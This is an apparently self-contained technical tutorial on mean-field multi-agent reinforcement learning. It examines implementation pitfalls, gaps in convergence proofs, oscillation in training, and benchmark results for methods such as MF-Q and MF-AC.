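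The targets are computed from a slow copy of the network because each update changes the Q-values, and without the copy the targets would shift with every update. In the actor-critic runs of one experiment, Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.01. At that rate, the copy would need 69 updates to close half the gap to the main network if the main network stayed fixed.

### A minus sign that reverses the policy

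In the original paper, Yang and colleagues print the Boltzmann policy used in step 1 with a minus sign in front of β, so code that copies the formula favors worse actions. With two actions worth 2 and 1 and β = 1, it picks the worse action 73% of the time, and a larger β raises that percentage.

The minus sign must be a slip, because the same paper assumes that the policy becomes greedy (always takes the highest-valued action) as the temperature falls to zero, which is true only without the minus sign. The sign probably comes from physics, where the probability that a system at temperature τ is in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/τ). That formula makes low-energy states more likely, so the sign has to change for a policy that should make high-valued actions more likely. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2020) repeat the minus sign in *Partially Observable Mean Field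 Reinforcement Learning*. Li, Qin and colleagues (2019) omit it in *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

The name of β is also confusing. Li and colleagues call it the temperature, and they lower the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 during training to limit exploration. But lowering β in the formula increases exploration. At β = 0.01, the actions worth 2 and 1 have almost equal chances, 50.25% and 49.75%. The temperature has to be 1/β, which is how Li and colleagues define it later, in their convergence proof. A temperature of 0.01 then means β = 100, and the agent practically never takes the worse action. It's worth testing any implementation on a state with one obviously best action before a long run.

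### What the agents share

The pseudocode gives every agent its own network, but agents in the published experiments mostly share one. Yang and colleagues used one Q-network for all the agents in the Gaussian Squeeze, a task where up to 1,000 agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 9 and try to bring the total close to a set level. The network also took as input an embedding, a list of numbers that identifies the agent. Li and colleagues trained a single pair of networks for the roughly 7,000 drivers in a simulated city. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues trained one network per team for battles between two teams.

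Because the agents share weights, they all learn from each other's experience, and the number of weights stays fixed as the group grows. But two agents with identical inputs must choose actions with the same probabilities. The embedding lets them differ when the task requires one to go left and the other right.

Each agent keeps its own reward, action and mean action. The mean action can differ between agents because they have different neighbours. In the original method, all agents share the same state, and each is assumed to observe all of it.

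The table gives settings from two studies as a starting point. The ride-sharing column is for an actor-critic method, which has a separate policy network.

| Setting | Yang and colleagues, battle game (MF-Q) | Li and colleagues, ride-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 for the Q-network, 0.001 for the policy network |
| Records per batch | 128 | 2,048 |
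| Replay buffer | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Exploration | rate falls from 1.0 to 0.05 over 2,000 rounds | temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.01 |

### The three-by-three grid by hand

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a game small enough to work out by hand. Nine agents stand on a three-by-three grid, and each one points up or down. The edges wrap around, so the top row is next to the bottom row and every agent has four neighbours. An agent's reward is the number of neighbours pointing the same way as it does, minus two.

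The mean action here is just the share of neighbours pointing up.

| Share of neighbours pointing up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pointing up | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for pointing down | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Both rows are linear in the share, because each neighbour contributes 2 for agreeing or −2 for disagreeing and the reward is the average of the four contributions. Averaging the neighbours' actions therefore loses nothing in this game. An agent needs a table of 10 values, instead of the 32 it would need if it listed all 16 combinations of its neighbours' actions.

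There is no state and no future to plan for, so the target is simply the reward and the update becomes

$$Q(a,\bar a)\leftarrow Q(a,\bar a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r-Q(a,\bar a)\,\big]$$

with α = 0.1. Take an agent that points down while all four neighbours point down. Its reward is 2. If its table currently gives 0.82 for this case, the new value is 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.938. (The printed caption has 0.93, and it labels the action as up. An agent pointing up among four neighbours pointing down would earn −2, so the label has to be wrong.)

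The 0.82 also follows from the update rule, since an entry that starts at 0 and receives a reward of 2 five times in a row reaches 0.819. A sixth reward of 2 takes it to 0.937. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 2, so the entry needs 51 updates to get within 0.01 of it. In the paper's final picture, the value of pointing down has reached 2 and all the agents have settled on down. They could equally have settled on up, since the rewards are symmetrical and only early chance favours one direction.

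Once the table is right, an agent whose four neighbours all point down chooses between a value of 2 for down and −2 for up. With β = 1, it points down 98% of the time. With the minus sign left in, it would point up 98% of the time, and the agents would never settle on a common direction.

### Responding to the last step

In step 1, each agent responds to what its neighbours did one step earlier, because all agents choose at the same moment. The delay comes up again in step 5, where the target depends on what the neighbours will do in the next state. Yang and colleagues' formula for v averages over the neighbours' possible next actions, but their pseudocode reuses the stored mean action instead. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues justify leaving out this average by arguing that the policies eventually become greedy. Greedy policies remove the randomness, but the neighbours' best actions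 can still change with the state, so the stored mean action can be out of date.

The delay can seriously hurt agents that are trying to match each other. If every agent in a four-by-four version of the grid game has a correct table and they start in a checkerboard, all four of each agent's neighbours point the other way. Every agent then switches at once, so the checkerboard only swaps colours and everyone earns −2 at every step. If one agent doesn't switch, its neighbours still follow their other neighbours, and the checkerboard returns a step later. Breaking the cycle takes several such slips at about the same time, so agents that explore very little can stay stuck for a long time.

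Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-level Mean Field*, tested how much the delay matters. They trained their method, a variant of MF-Q that sorts agents into groups, with and without the delay on a battle between two teams, using three random seeds for each version. The final rewards were 375.03 and 370.81, a difference of 1.1%, and they concluded that the delay has only a slight effect. They don't state which reward belongs to which version.

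With so few runs, the test can rule out only a large effect. The rewards varied between seeds by about 25 in one version and 36 in the other, so the uncertainty in the difference is about six times the difference. The test could easily have missed a true gap of 10%. The result is still plausible for battles, where the share of agents attacking or moving probably changes little from one step to the next. It is weak evidence about games like the checkerboard, where all the agents can switch actions at once.

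Where the delay does hurt, the agents can work out their responses before they act. Yang and colleagues describe their method as alternating between computing the mean actions from the policies and computing the policies from the mean actions. A simulator can repeat this cycle several times within one step and move the agents only once the mean actions stop changing. Real drivers or robots would have to exchange their intended actions several times before every move.

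### The actor-critic version

Yang and colleagues also give an actor-critic version, MF-AC, which splits the work between two networks. The critic is the same Q-network as before, with the mean action as an input and the same loss. The actor is a separate network with weights θ that outputs action probabilities directly, so there is no Boltzmann formula to get wrong. The actor learns by following the gradient

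$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q_\phi(s,a,\bar a)$$

which makes an action more likely in proportion to the value that the critic gives it. In the pseudocode the actor's only input is the state. A trained agent can therefore act without knowing what its neighbours just did, which removes the delay from its choice, although the critic's target still has it. The drawback is that the agent can respond to its neighbours only as far as the state reveals what they are doing. In the grid game, which has no state, an actor could only learn a fixed probability of pointing up. Yang and colleagues shared one critic among all the agents in the Gaussian Squeeze but kept the actors separate.

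### Choosing whose actions to average

The method doesn't specify which agents count as neighbours, and Yang and colleagues write that this depends on the application. The simplest choice is to include every other agent. The program adds up all the one-hot actions once, then for each agent subtracts its own action from the total and divides by the number of other agents, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the group. But this average mixes actions from a nearby fight with actions from one on the far side of the map.

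Limiting the neighbourhood to agents within some distance fixes this but requires a neighbour search at every step. It also introduces error, because agents move in and out of range and the mean action from the previous step may describe different agents from the ones nearby now. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues argue that the original method works only if the neighbourhood covers the whole environment. This seems too strong, because an agent can always average whoever is in range. Their argument is more convincing when agents move fast compared with the radius.

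Li and colleagues trained simulated drivers for the ride-sharing company DiDi to choose passengers' orders. A driver can take any order that starts within a distance r, so two drivers can compete for the same order only if they are less than 2r apart. Li and colleagues therefore used 2r as the neighbourhood radius. The same reasoning applies to other problems. In a battle game, for instance, a sensible radius is at least the distance from which an enemy can reach an agent and attack it.

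Inside this radius, Li and colleagues compute the number of drivers arriving in the neighbourhood divided by the number of orders available there, instead of a mean action. In their example, two drivers and three orders give 2/3. A driver's action is an order with a start and a destination, and the set of open orders changes all the time, so there is no fixed list of actions to take shares of. The ratio measures competition directly. It also avoids one of the losses described earlier, because doubling the drivers while the orders stay the same doubles the ratio but can leave the shares of a mean action unchanged.

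Only the critic uses the ratio, so drivers need it during training but not afterwards. In a simulator built from three weeks of DiDi's data, drivers trained with the ratio earned 7.78% more in total than under random assignment, and drivers trained without it earned 6.27% more. The two methods differed only in the ratio, so it added about 1.5 percentage points, a modest gain compared with that from learning alone.

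In games with two sides, the simplest way to avoid mixing allies' and enemies' actions is to average only teammates' actions and represent enemies only through the state. A later section covers separate averages for each kind of neighbour.

### Agents that die, wait or act at different times

Deaths cause less trouble for MF-Q than for methods that list every agent's action. Yang and colleagues left one well-known method out of their battle tests because its network needs a fixed number of agents. The pseudocode for MF-Q still leaves a few details to the implementer. A dead agent should drop out of its neighbours' averages straight away. It has no next state, so the target for its last record is the reward alone. If an agent has no neighbours left, a list of zeros is a reasonable input, because real shares always add up to 1 and the network can learn to tell the two apart. The same list can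 be used at the first step of each game, when there is no previous mean action. Without this reset, the agents would begin each game by responding to the end of the last one.

Idle agents are harder to handle. Adding "no action" to the one-hot list works if most agents act at every step, but if only a few do, that entry dominates the average. Reusing idle agents' last actions adds the bias mentioned earlier. It can also mislead their neighbours because, as Shan Yang points out, an old action may come from a policy the agent has since dropped.

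Yang tested the replacement described earlier, the share of agents in each situation, by varying how many agents act at once. In one game, 100 agents each choose one of five resources worth between 0.5 and 1.5. An agent's reward is the value of its resource minus the square of the share of agents that chose it. The agents chose one at a time, in batches of various sizes, or all together, and the trained agents' average reward stayed between 1.109 and 1.158 in every case. Yang compared them with agents that always take the resource with the highest reward at that moment. Those agents received 1.107 when they chose one at a time, because each could see where the others had gone. When all 100 chose together they received 0.5, because they all saw the same empty resources and took the most valuable one.

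This shows that the share of agents in each situation works as an input at any pace of decisions, at least when the agents are interchangeable. Yang considers existing mean-field methods inapplicable here and didn't test them, so the result doesn't show whether MF-Q with a "no action" entry would have failed. The new method also learns a policy directly instead of a Q-function, so switching to it means changing more than the input.

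### Agents that cannot see all their neighbours

MF-Q assumes that each agent knows its mean action exactly. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues drop this assumption and let the agent estimate the mean action from the neighbours it can see. Their tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. The agent starts with a number ηₗ for each action l, which acts like a few imaginary sightings, and adds cₗ, the number of visible neighbours that took that action. The expected share of each action is then

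$$\mathbb E[\theta_l]=\frac{\eta_l+c_l}{\sum_m(\eta_m+c_m)}$$

Suppose there are three actions, each η is 1, and the agent sees two neighbours go left, one stay and one go right. The plain average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), while the Dirichlet estimate is (3/7, 2/7, 2/7), or about (0.43, 0.29, 0.29). An agent that sees nobody gets one third for each action, so the estimate always exists. As the agent sees more neighbours, the imaginary neighbours added by η matter less.

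The agent averages several random samples from the distribution, rather than using the expected shares, and feeds the result to its Q-network in place of the mean action. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues intend the noise from sampling to push agents out of poor habits they would otherwise settle into, and they advise against taking either very many samples or very few. In the example, a single sample of the share going left typically differs from 0.43 by about 0.17. The average of 100 samples differs by about 0.02, which leaves very little noise.

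They also handle a harder case in which the chance of seeing another agent falls with distance d as exp(−d). An agent one unit away is visible 37% of the time, and one three units away only 5% of the time. The Q-network takes an extra input, which the agent estimates from the distances of those it sees. This input is meant to indicate how much may be hidden, which matters when the agent chooses between attacking and moving away.

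In the main test, two teams of 25 fought each other. Agents could not see others more than six units away, so each saw six to eight of the 50 on average. After training, teams using the estimate won more than half of their 1,000 games against each of the other methods, including MF-Q with a plain average of the visible agents. In a game of 20 predators and 40 prey, teams using the estimate again won more of the final contests, but their lead during training was not statistically significant.

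It isn't clear why the estimate helps, since it uses only the visible agents and the imaginary sightings and so adds no information about the hidden agents. If the visible agents behave differently from the rest, perhaps because they are the ones fighting, the estimate is as wrong about the whole group as the plain average is. The gain probably comes from the added noise, or from smoothing out the jumps in the plain average when an agent sees only two or three others. Someone who wants the same benefit could therefore try more exploration first, which is a smaller change.

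Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, raise a different objection. In their example, an agent in a battle sees several teammates, most of them moving down. The Dirichlet calculation gives 0.42 for down and 0.31 for up, but the agent ought to move up to help its team surround the enemy. They conclude that the estimate leads agents to poor choices and propose a network that picks out the neighbours that matter most. But MF-Q agents don't have to copy their neighbours' average. It is an input to the Q-network, which can learn that up is the best move when most teammates go down. The network will fail to learn this only if the same average also occurs when down is the better move and nothing in the agent's view distinguishes the two situations.

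## Checking whether learning settles, and on what

Even agents that see all their neighbours may never settle on stable behaviour, because each agent's policy depends on the mean action, which in turn depends on everyone's policies. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. MF-Q gets around it by having agents respond to the previous step's mean action. Yang and colleagues prove that the values learned this way converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, but their proof has gaps, one of which can be shown with a group of drivers choosing between two roads.

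### The 2018 theorem

The theorem covers games with finitely many states, with a table of values instead of a neural network. It rests on four conditions:

- The agents try every action in every state infinitely often, and the rewards stay below some fixed size.
- The policies keep exploring but become greedy in the limit. For a Boltzmann policy, this means that the temperature falls to zero.
- At every stage of training, the current Q-values in a state define a one-off game. Each such game must meet the condition that Nash Q-learning also needs, an equilibrium that is either best for everyone at once (a global optimum) or a saddle point.
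- The learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n at the nth update qualifies. The constant 0.0001 that Yang and colleagues used in their battle game doesn't.

The proof follows the gap between the current values and the Nash values, Δ = Q − Q*. Subtracting Q* from both sides of the update rule gives

$$\Delta\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\Delta+\alpha\,\big(F^{\text{Nash}}+c\big)$$

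$$F^{\text{Nash}}=r+\gamma\,v^{\text{Nash}}(s')-Q^*,\qquad c=\gamma\,\big[v^{\text{MF}}(s')-v^{\text{Nash}}(s')\big]$$

v^Nash is the value an agent would receive in the equilibrium of the next state's one-off game, and v^MF is the value that MF-Q uses in its target instead. Hu and Wellman showed that under the stage-game condition, F^Nash is on average no larger than γ times the largest remaining gap, so it moves the values towards Q*. If c also shrinks to zero, a standard result on noisy iterations guarantees that Δ shrinks to zero.

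The argument therefore depends on c vanishing. Yang and colleagues argue that it does from two claims, neither of which holds in general: that the loop between policies and mean actions settles on a single point, and that all the equilibria allowed by the stage-game condition have the same value.

(Q* is also defined over joint actions, whereas MF-Q's table has entries only for mean actions. The two can agree only where averaging loses nothing.)

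### A temperature that must be both high and low

The argument that the loop settles is in the paper's appendix. With two actions, the Boltzmann probability of choosing one of them is an S-shaped function of D/T, where D is the difference between the two Q-values and T is the temperature. The steepest slope of that S-curve is 1/4, so a change in D moves the probability by at most 1/(4T) times as much. If each Q-value changes by at most K per unit of input, D changes by at most 2K, and the probability by at most

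$$\frac{1}{4T}\cdot 2K=\frac{K}{2T}$$

per unit. When T is greater than K/2, this factor is below 1. Every pass through the loop then brings any two starting points closer together, so the loop has exactly one resting point and always reaches it.

The paper's main text requires a "sufficiently low temperature β" for this result, while the appendix derives that the temperature must be high. The wording comes from the naming problem described earlier, since a low β is a high temperature.

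The proof that the loop settles needs T above K/2, but the theorem also requires policies to become greedy, which sends T to zero. Once T drops below K/2, the proof no longer applies. Keeping T above K/2 doesn't give the theorem's result either, because the policies then stay random and v^MF approaches the value of that random behaviour instead of the Nash value.

The printed derivation also varies the wrong quantity. It changes the agent's own action and holds the mean action fixed, but the loop that has to settle runs through the mean action. If K instead measures how steeply Q changes with the mean action, the same algebra gives the same threshold for that loop.

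### Equilibria with different values

The claim that all the allowed equilibria have the same value fails in a hunting game that isn't in the paper. Each hunter chooses either deer or rabbits. A rabbit hunter gets 1.5 whatever the others do, and a deer hunter gets 2 times the share of the other hunters who also choose deer. If everyone hunts deer, everyone gets 2, the most anyone can get, so this is a global optimum. If everyone hunts rabbits, everyone gets 1.5 and nobody loses when others deviate, so this is a saddle point.

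Yang and colleagues treat the two kinds of equilibrium as mutually exclusive and show that equilibria of the same kind have equal values. This game has one of each, worth 2 and 1.5. Nash Q-learning could be set to use either one, but MF-Q never computes an equilibrium, so it has no step that chooses between them. Untrained hunters choose at random, so about half go after deer. Hunting deer then yields a reward of only 1, so the hunters shift towards rabbits, and nearly all of them end up hunting rabbits as the temperature falls. With γ = 0.95, they collect a discounted total of 30 instead of 40.

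Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stage-game condition is strong, but say it "appears not to be a necessary condition" for convergence in practice, and that Hu and Wellman found the same for Nash Q-learning. This is plausible, and Yang and colleagues' training runs support it. But it doesn't address which outcome the agents converge to. The hunting game satisfies the condition, and the hunters still settle on the worse outcome.

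### Two roads

Suppose many drivers choose between roads A and B, and a driver's cost is the share of the other drivers on the same road. Everyone prefers the emptier road. If x is the share that took road A last time, the value of A is −x and the value of B is −(1 − x). Drivers who know these values and follow a Boltzmann policy produce the next share

$$x'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((2x-1)/T\big)}$$

Each value changes by 1 when x changes by 1, so K = 1 and the loop should settle when T is above 0.5. The formula gives the same threshold, because near an even split a small excess of drivers on road A becomes a shortage 1/(2T) times as large at the next step. The imbalance halves at each step when T = 1, but when T = 0.2 it grows, at first by a factor of 2.5 per step, until one road is almost empty.

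| Temperature | Share on road A after starting at 0.6 | Long-run behaviour | Average cost in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.52, 0.49 | settles at 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.42, 0.57, 0.44 | settles at 0.5, slowly | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.39, 0.62, 0.37 | swings between 0.24 and 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.27, 0.91, 0.02 | swings between 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.99 |

Starting from an even split doesn't help for long, because with 100 drivers choosing at random, the share on road A typically differs from one half by about 0.05. At T = 0.2, that error grows into a full oscillation within a few steps.

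The game even satisfies the stage-game condition. A driver who chooses a road by tossing a coin loses one half on average whatever the others do, so everyone tossing coins is a saddle point. All the theorem's conditions can hold, including a temperature that falls to zero, while the drivers still end up crowding onto one road and then the other.

*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) studies a left-or-right game that leads to this formula. Its general theorem guarantees that learning settles when T is above 1, and in the experiments it settled at 0.7 and above. The calculation above puts the true threshold at 0.5, half the value the theorem requires.

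A low temperature isn't always a problem. When K/(2T) is above 1, the loop may have several resting points if agents want to join the crowd, or one that it can't reach if they want to avoid it. In the grid game, agents want to match their neighbours and K is 4, so the threshold temperature is 2. Below that, if everyone responds to the same average, the group moves towards all up or all down and stays there.

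One remedy is for agents to respond to a running average of past shares instead of the latest share. If the running average moves a fraction κ of the way to each new share, the road game settles whenever κ(1 + 1/(2T)) is below 2. At T = 0.2, κ must be below about 0.57. Cui and Koeppl tested fictitious play, a related method that averages over all past rounds. It reached the equilibrium in the left-or-right game, but not in rock-paper-scissors or an epidemic game, where they had to combine it with a higher temperature.

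### What later proofs require

Later work has mostly kept the theorem's conditions or replaced them with a high temperature. Li and colleagues extended the proof from tables to approximated Q-functions under the same assumptions, with the same constant K/(2T) limiting how fast the policy may change. Their training run ended at a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, T > K/2 holds only if K is below 0.02, which would mean the Q-values hardly depend on the neighbours. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) still uses the stage-game condition, which it describes as classical.

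Much of the stronger theory concerns mean-field games, where agents respond to the distribution of the crowd over states. The algorithm in *Learning Mean-Field Games* (2019) alternates between training an agent against a fixed crowd and updating the crowd, and its convergence proof relies on a smooth Boltzmann-type policy. Cui and Koeppl show why some smoothing is needed. When two actions are tied, a tiny change in the crowd can flip the best response. They prove that if agents always pick from a finite list of policies, as greedy agents do, the loop can't be a contraction, meaning it can't reliably bring different crowd distributions closer together, which is the property that would guarantee it settles. The only exception is the trivial case where the crowd's next distribution is the same whatever the current one is.

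They also prove that a high enough temperature makes the loop settle, while a low enough one brings its resting points close to an equilibrium. Whether any temperature does both depends on the game, and they found none for a large taxi-dispatch problem. They measured exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while the crowd stays as it is. In the epidemic game, the lowest exploitability with a fixed temperature was about 0.281. They reduced it to about 0.068 by changing the policy that the smoothing pulls agents towards. That policy started as uniform random choice, and after each batch of rounds they replaced it with the latest trained policy and raised the temperature.

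The most explicit threshold comes from Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*. They require the temperature to be above a limit that can be calculated from the game, and the crowd to have only a weak influence on how each agent's state changes. In their example, users choose between a reliable, expensive network route and a cheap one, and connections get worse as more users are stuck with a bad one. The limit there is 0.793. They ran the game at 2.0, where each round cuts the distance to equilibrium by at least 29%, and reached equilibrium in 20 rounds. But at that temperature, agents choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 pick the better one only 62% of the time. Akbaş and colleagues cite the objection that such guarantees need heavy smoothing, which biases the resulting equilibrium. Their learning method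 also needs a simulator that can be set to any crowd distribution, which MF-Q doesn't need.

Shan Yang instead proves that there is only one equilibrium if crowding lowers an agent's value strongly enough, as it tends to do in congestion games. Learning may still not reach it. The road game has only one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, but drivers who respond to the last average at a low temperature never reach it. Yang's convergence result is for a different algorithm, which changes the policy by gradient steps. Yang also points out that filling in idle agents' old actions invalidates MF-Q's convergence guarantee.

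### Settling on a poor outcome

Reaching a Nash equilibrium only means that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In Garrido-Merchán's example from earlier, selfish drivers all take the road that gets congested and each incur a cost of 1, although an even split would lower the average cost to 0.75.

Boltzmann drivers who respond to the last average settle here too, at least at moderate temperatures. At T = 1, 60% of them take the congested road and the average cost is 0.76. At T = 0.2, 76% take it and the average cost is 0.82. Lowering the temperature brings the drivers closer to equilibrium but raises their average cost, so judging the policies by their distance from equilibrium would favor the worse one.

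Guarantees for the group are better when the agents cooperate. In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020) consider N identical agents whose central controller maximises their average reward. They prove that this average differs by at most C/√N from that of an infinite crowd following the same policy. C doesn't depend on N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. A policy that is optimal for the infinite crowd is therefore nearly optimal for a large real group.

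The proof needs rewards, state changes and policies that all vary smoothly with the crowd, and it also requires

$$\gamma\,(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi)<1$$

L_P measures how strongly the crowd affects an agent's next state, and L_Π measures how strongly the policy responds to the crowd. With γ = 0.95, the value used in many MF-Q experiments, the condition is very restrictive. Even if the crowd has no effect on state changes, L_Π must stay below 0.053. Moving the entire crowd from one state to another could then shift an agent's action probabilities by only about five percentage points.

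The guarantee also doesn't transfer to MF-Q, which has no central controller and lets each agent pursue its own reward. The algorithm Gu and colleagues analyse learns one value for the whole crowd's distribution and policy together. If the agents are meant to cooperate, the reward has to reflect that. Giving each driver the group's average reward removes the conflict of interest, but leaves each driver with very little influence on its own reward.

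### Finite crowds and hard games

For selfish agents, the earlier 1/√N bound also has conditions. Shan Yang's version holds only if the crowd has limited influence on state changes. The rate comes from independent random choices averaging out. Shared randomness, such as weather that affects every driver, doesn't average out, and Carmona and Laurière warn that it can keep agents correlated even in an infinite population.

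Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show how badly the approximation can fail without such limits. In their game, which has six states and two actions, agents start on the left or the right, and the chance of moving to one side rises steeply with the share of agents already there. An infinite crowd stays evenly split, but a finite one starts with a random imbalance of about 1/√N, which grows roughly fivefold every two steps. With a million agents, the imbalance starts near 0.001 and becomes as large as the crowd itself in about ten steps. The mean-field solution is unreliable in this game unless the number of agents is at least of order 2^H, where H is the number of steps.

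For games with N agents that continue indefinitely, there is a proven error bound of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N, provided that the movement of the crowd never amplifies differences. With γ = 0.95, (1 − γ)⁻³ is 8,000. If the unstated constant is 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound falls below the largest possible total discounted reward, 20, only with more than 160,000 agents. Where differences can grow, there are games in which the error shrinks no faster than N to the power −log₂(1/γ), which is −0.074 at γ = 0.95. Going from a thousand agents to a million then reduces this lower limit on the error by only 40%, compared with 97% at the usual 1/√N rate.

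Finding the equilibrium can also be hard, even for the infinite crowd. Yardim and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game with many players, the task that limits Nash Q-learning. This is true even for games with two time steps in which the crowd affects only the rewards. The smaller task of finding a stable crowd under a fixed policy is also PPAD-complete if the crowd can affect state changes.

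These are worst-case results, and Yardim and colleagues stress that they are not a reason to discard mean-field games. The theorems also concern games defined over distributions of states, so they don't apply directly to MF-Q. But they make it unlikely that anyone will prove MF-Q converges quickly in every game. A proof has to assume a favorable condition, such as a high temperature, agents that are only weakly affected by the crowd, or agents that dislike crowding, and a user has to check whether their game meets it.

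### Oscillation in training curves

The usual training curve, average reward over time, can hide oscillation completely. In the road game at T = 0.2, the average cost is 0.99 whether the crowd is on road A or road B, so the curve is flat, as it would be if the group had converged on a poor policy. Averaging the actions over time is just as misleading, because each road carries half the traffic in the long run, as it would in equilibrium.

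The clearest check is to plot the share of agents choosing each action at every step. If drivers are swinging, the line alternates between high and low, and the shares at consecutive steps are strongly negatively correlated. Some cycles are longer than two steps, so it also helps to plot the distance between the current shares and those at the end of the run. Cui and Koeppl did this for their epidemic game, and at the lowest temperature the distance rose and fell periodically instead of shrinking. They also reported the lowest and highest exploitability over the last ten rounds. A lasting gap between the two means the policies are still moving.

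As the temperature falls toward the threshold, disturbances take longer to die out, which often gives a warning before the swings begin. In the road game, an imbalance shrinks by half at each step at T = 1, but by only a sixth at T = 0.6. If swings start at the same temperature in every run, restarting from a saved copy with the temperature held slightly above that point should stop them. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something else, such as a learning rate that is too high.

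The training loss is a poor test of whether learning has settled, or on what, because drivers with a correct table have no prediction error and still swing between roads. Comparing the Q-values with the returns agents actually collect is more useful. With γ = 0.95, a swinging driver whose target reuses the last mean action expects a total future cost of about 0.3, because the other road always looks empty. The driver's actual cost is about 19.7, compared with 10 in equilibrium.

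Averaging curves over random seeds and saving the best checkpoint are both common, and both make these signs harder to see. Averaging smooths out swings that happen at different times in different runs, and it blends runs that settled on different equilibria into a middle value that no run reached. The best checkpoint may come from a lucky moment in a cycle. Cui and Koeppl found that unsettled runs sometimes passed through policies with lower exploitability than any settled run, but had no way to know in advance when to stop.

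## Measuring the trained agents against simpler methods

Trained agents need to be compared with simpler methods, because a run that settles on good behaviour may still do no better than one of them would have. In 2018, Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q with other methods on three tasks that researchers still use. The results show that MF-Q can learn in groups where other methods struggle, but they give much less evidence about what is lost by averaging. In two of the tasks, the mean action contains everything an agent needs to know about the others, and in the third, MF-Q was not compared with any method that had more information than it did.

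### The Gaussian Squeeze

In the Gaussian Squeeze, each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group earns a reward that depends only on the total x:

$$G(x)=x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Yang and colleagues describe the agents as traffic controllers who each send some vehicles onto a main road and want it full but not jammed. With their settings, μ = 400 and σ = 200, the reward peaks at about 423, when the total is about 445 vehicles. The best total is the same for any number of agents, so 100 agents should send an average of about 4.5 vehicles each, and 1,000 agents should average less than half a vehicle each.

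"Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares MF-Q and MF-AC with four other methods in groups of 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. The four are independent Q-learning, two variants of it (FMQ and Rec-FMQ) that favour actions which have often earned high rewards, and MAAC, an actor-critic method whose critic takes every agent's action as a separate input. With 100 agents, all six methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000, MF-Q and MF-AC learned to hit the target, MF-Q more quickly, while the other four learned nothing useful.

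Some arithmetic that isn't in the paper helps in reading this result.

| Agents | Reward if everyone picks at random | Best reward if everyone picks the same number | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 413 | 400 (all pick 4) | 423 |
| 500 | practically 0 | 389 (all pick 1) | 423 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.12 (all pick 1) | 423 |

With 100 agents the task is almost solved before training starts, because random choices average 4.5, so we can't judge any of the six methods by its good result there. With 500 agents, random choices add up to about 2,250, where the reward is around 10⁻³⁴. The agents get no usable signal until their average choice falls below about 1.8, or below about 0.9 in a group of 1,000. How soon that happens depends on the network's starting weights and how the agents explore, so a method could fail through bad luck. Yang and colleagues don't say how many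 times they repeated each run.

They say the mean action helps agents learn despite the noise from other agents' exploration, which is plausible. Suppose 5% of 1,000 agents pick at random while the total is near 600. Their choices alone make the total vary by about 35 from step to step, and the reward by about 64. An agent that raises its own number by 1 changes the reward by only about 2. An independent learner can't see what causes the large changes in reward, but an MF-Q agent also sees the others' average action, so its network can attribute the changes to that.

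The group of 1,000 is the hard case because the agents shouldn't all pick the same number. About 445 should pick 1 and the rest 0. Yang and colleagues scored every method with exploration turned off, so each agent took the action it valued most highly. Agents that share a network and receive the same inputs would then all pick the same number and earn at most 0.12. The identifying embedding described earlier prevents this by letting the network value 1 most highly for one agent and 0 for another. Random choice would also have prevented it, since agents that each picked 1 with probability 0.445 and 0 otherwise would earn about 420 on average, but scoring without exploration ruled that out. Independent Q-learning and its two variants had the same embedding as MF-Q, so they didn't fail for lack of one.

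At a fixed group size, this task could not have exposed information lost by averaging. An agent that knows its own number needs only the sum of the others' numbers, which it can calculate from the mean action. MAAC's critic received every action separately, 10,000 inputs for 1,000 agents, and it still failed. The task favors methods with a small input that is easy to learn from, such as MF-Q.

### The Ising model

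For the second task, Yang and colleagues turned the magnet model that inspired the method into a game. On a 20 by 20 grid, each of 400 agents points up (+1) or down (−1) and earns

$$r_j=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k} a_j a_k$$

where the sum runs over its four neighbours and λ sets how strongly spins want to line up. The three-by-three grid game described earlier is a small copy of this one with λ = 1.

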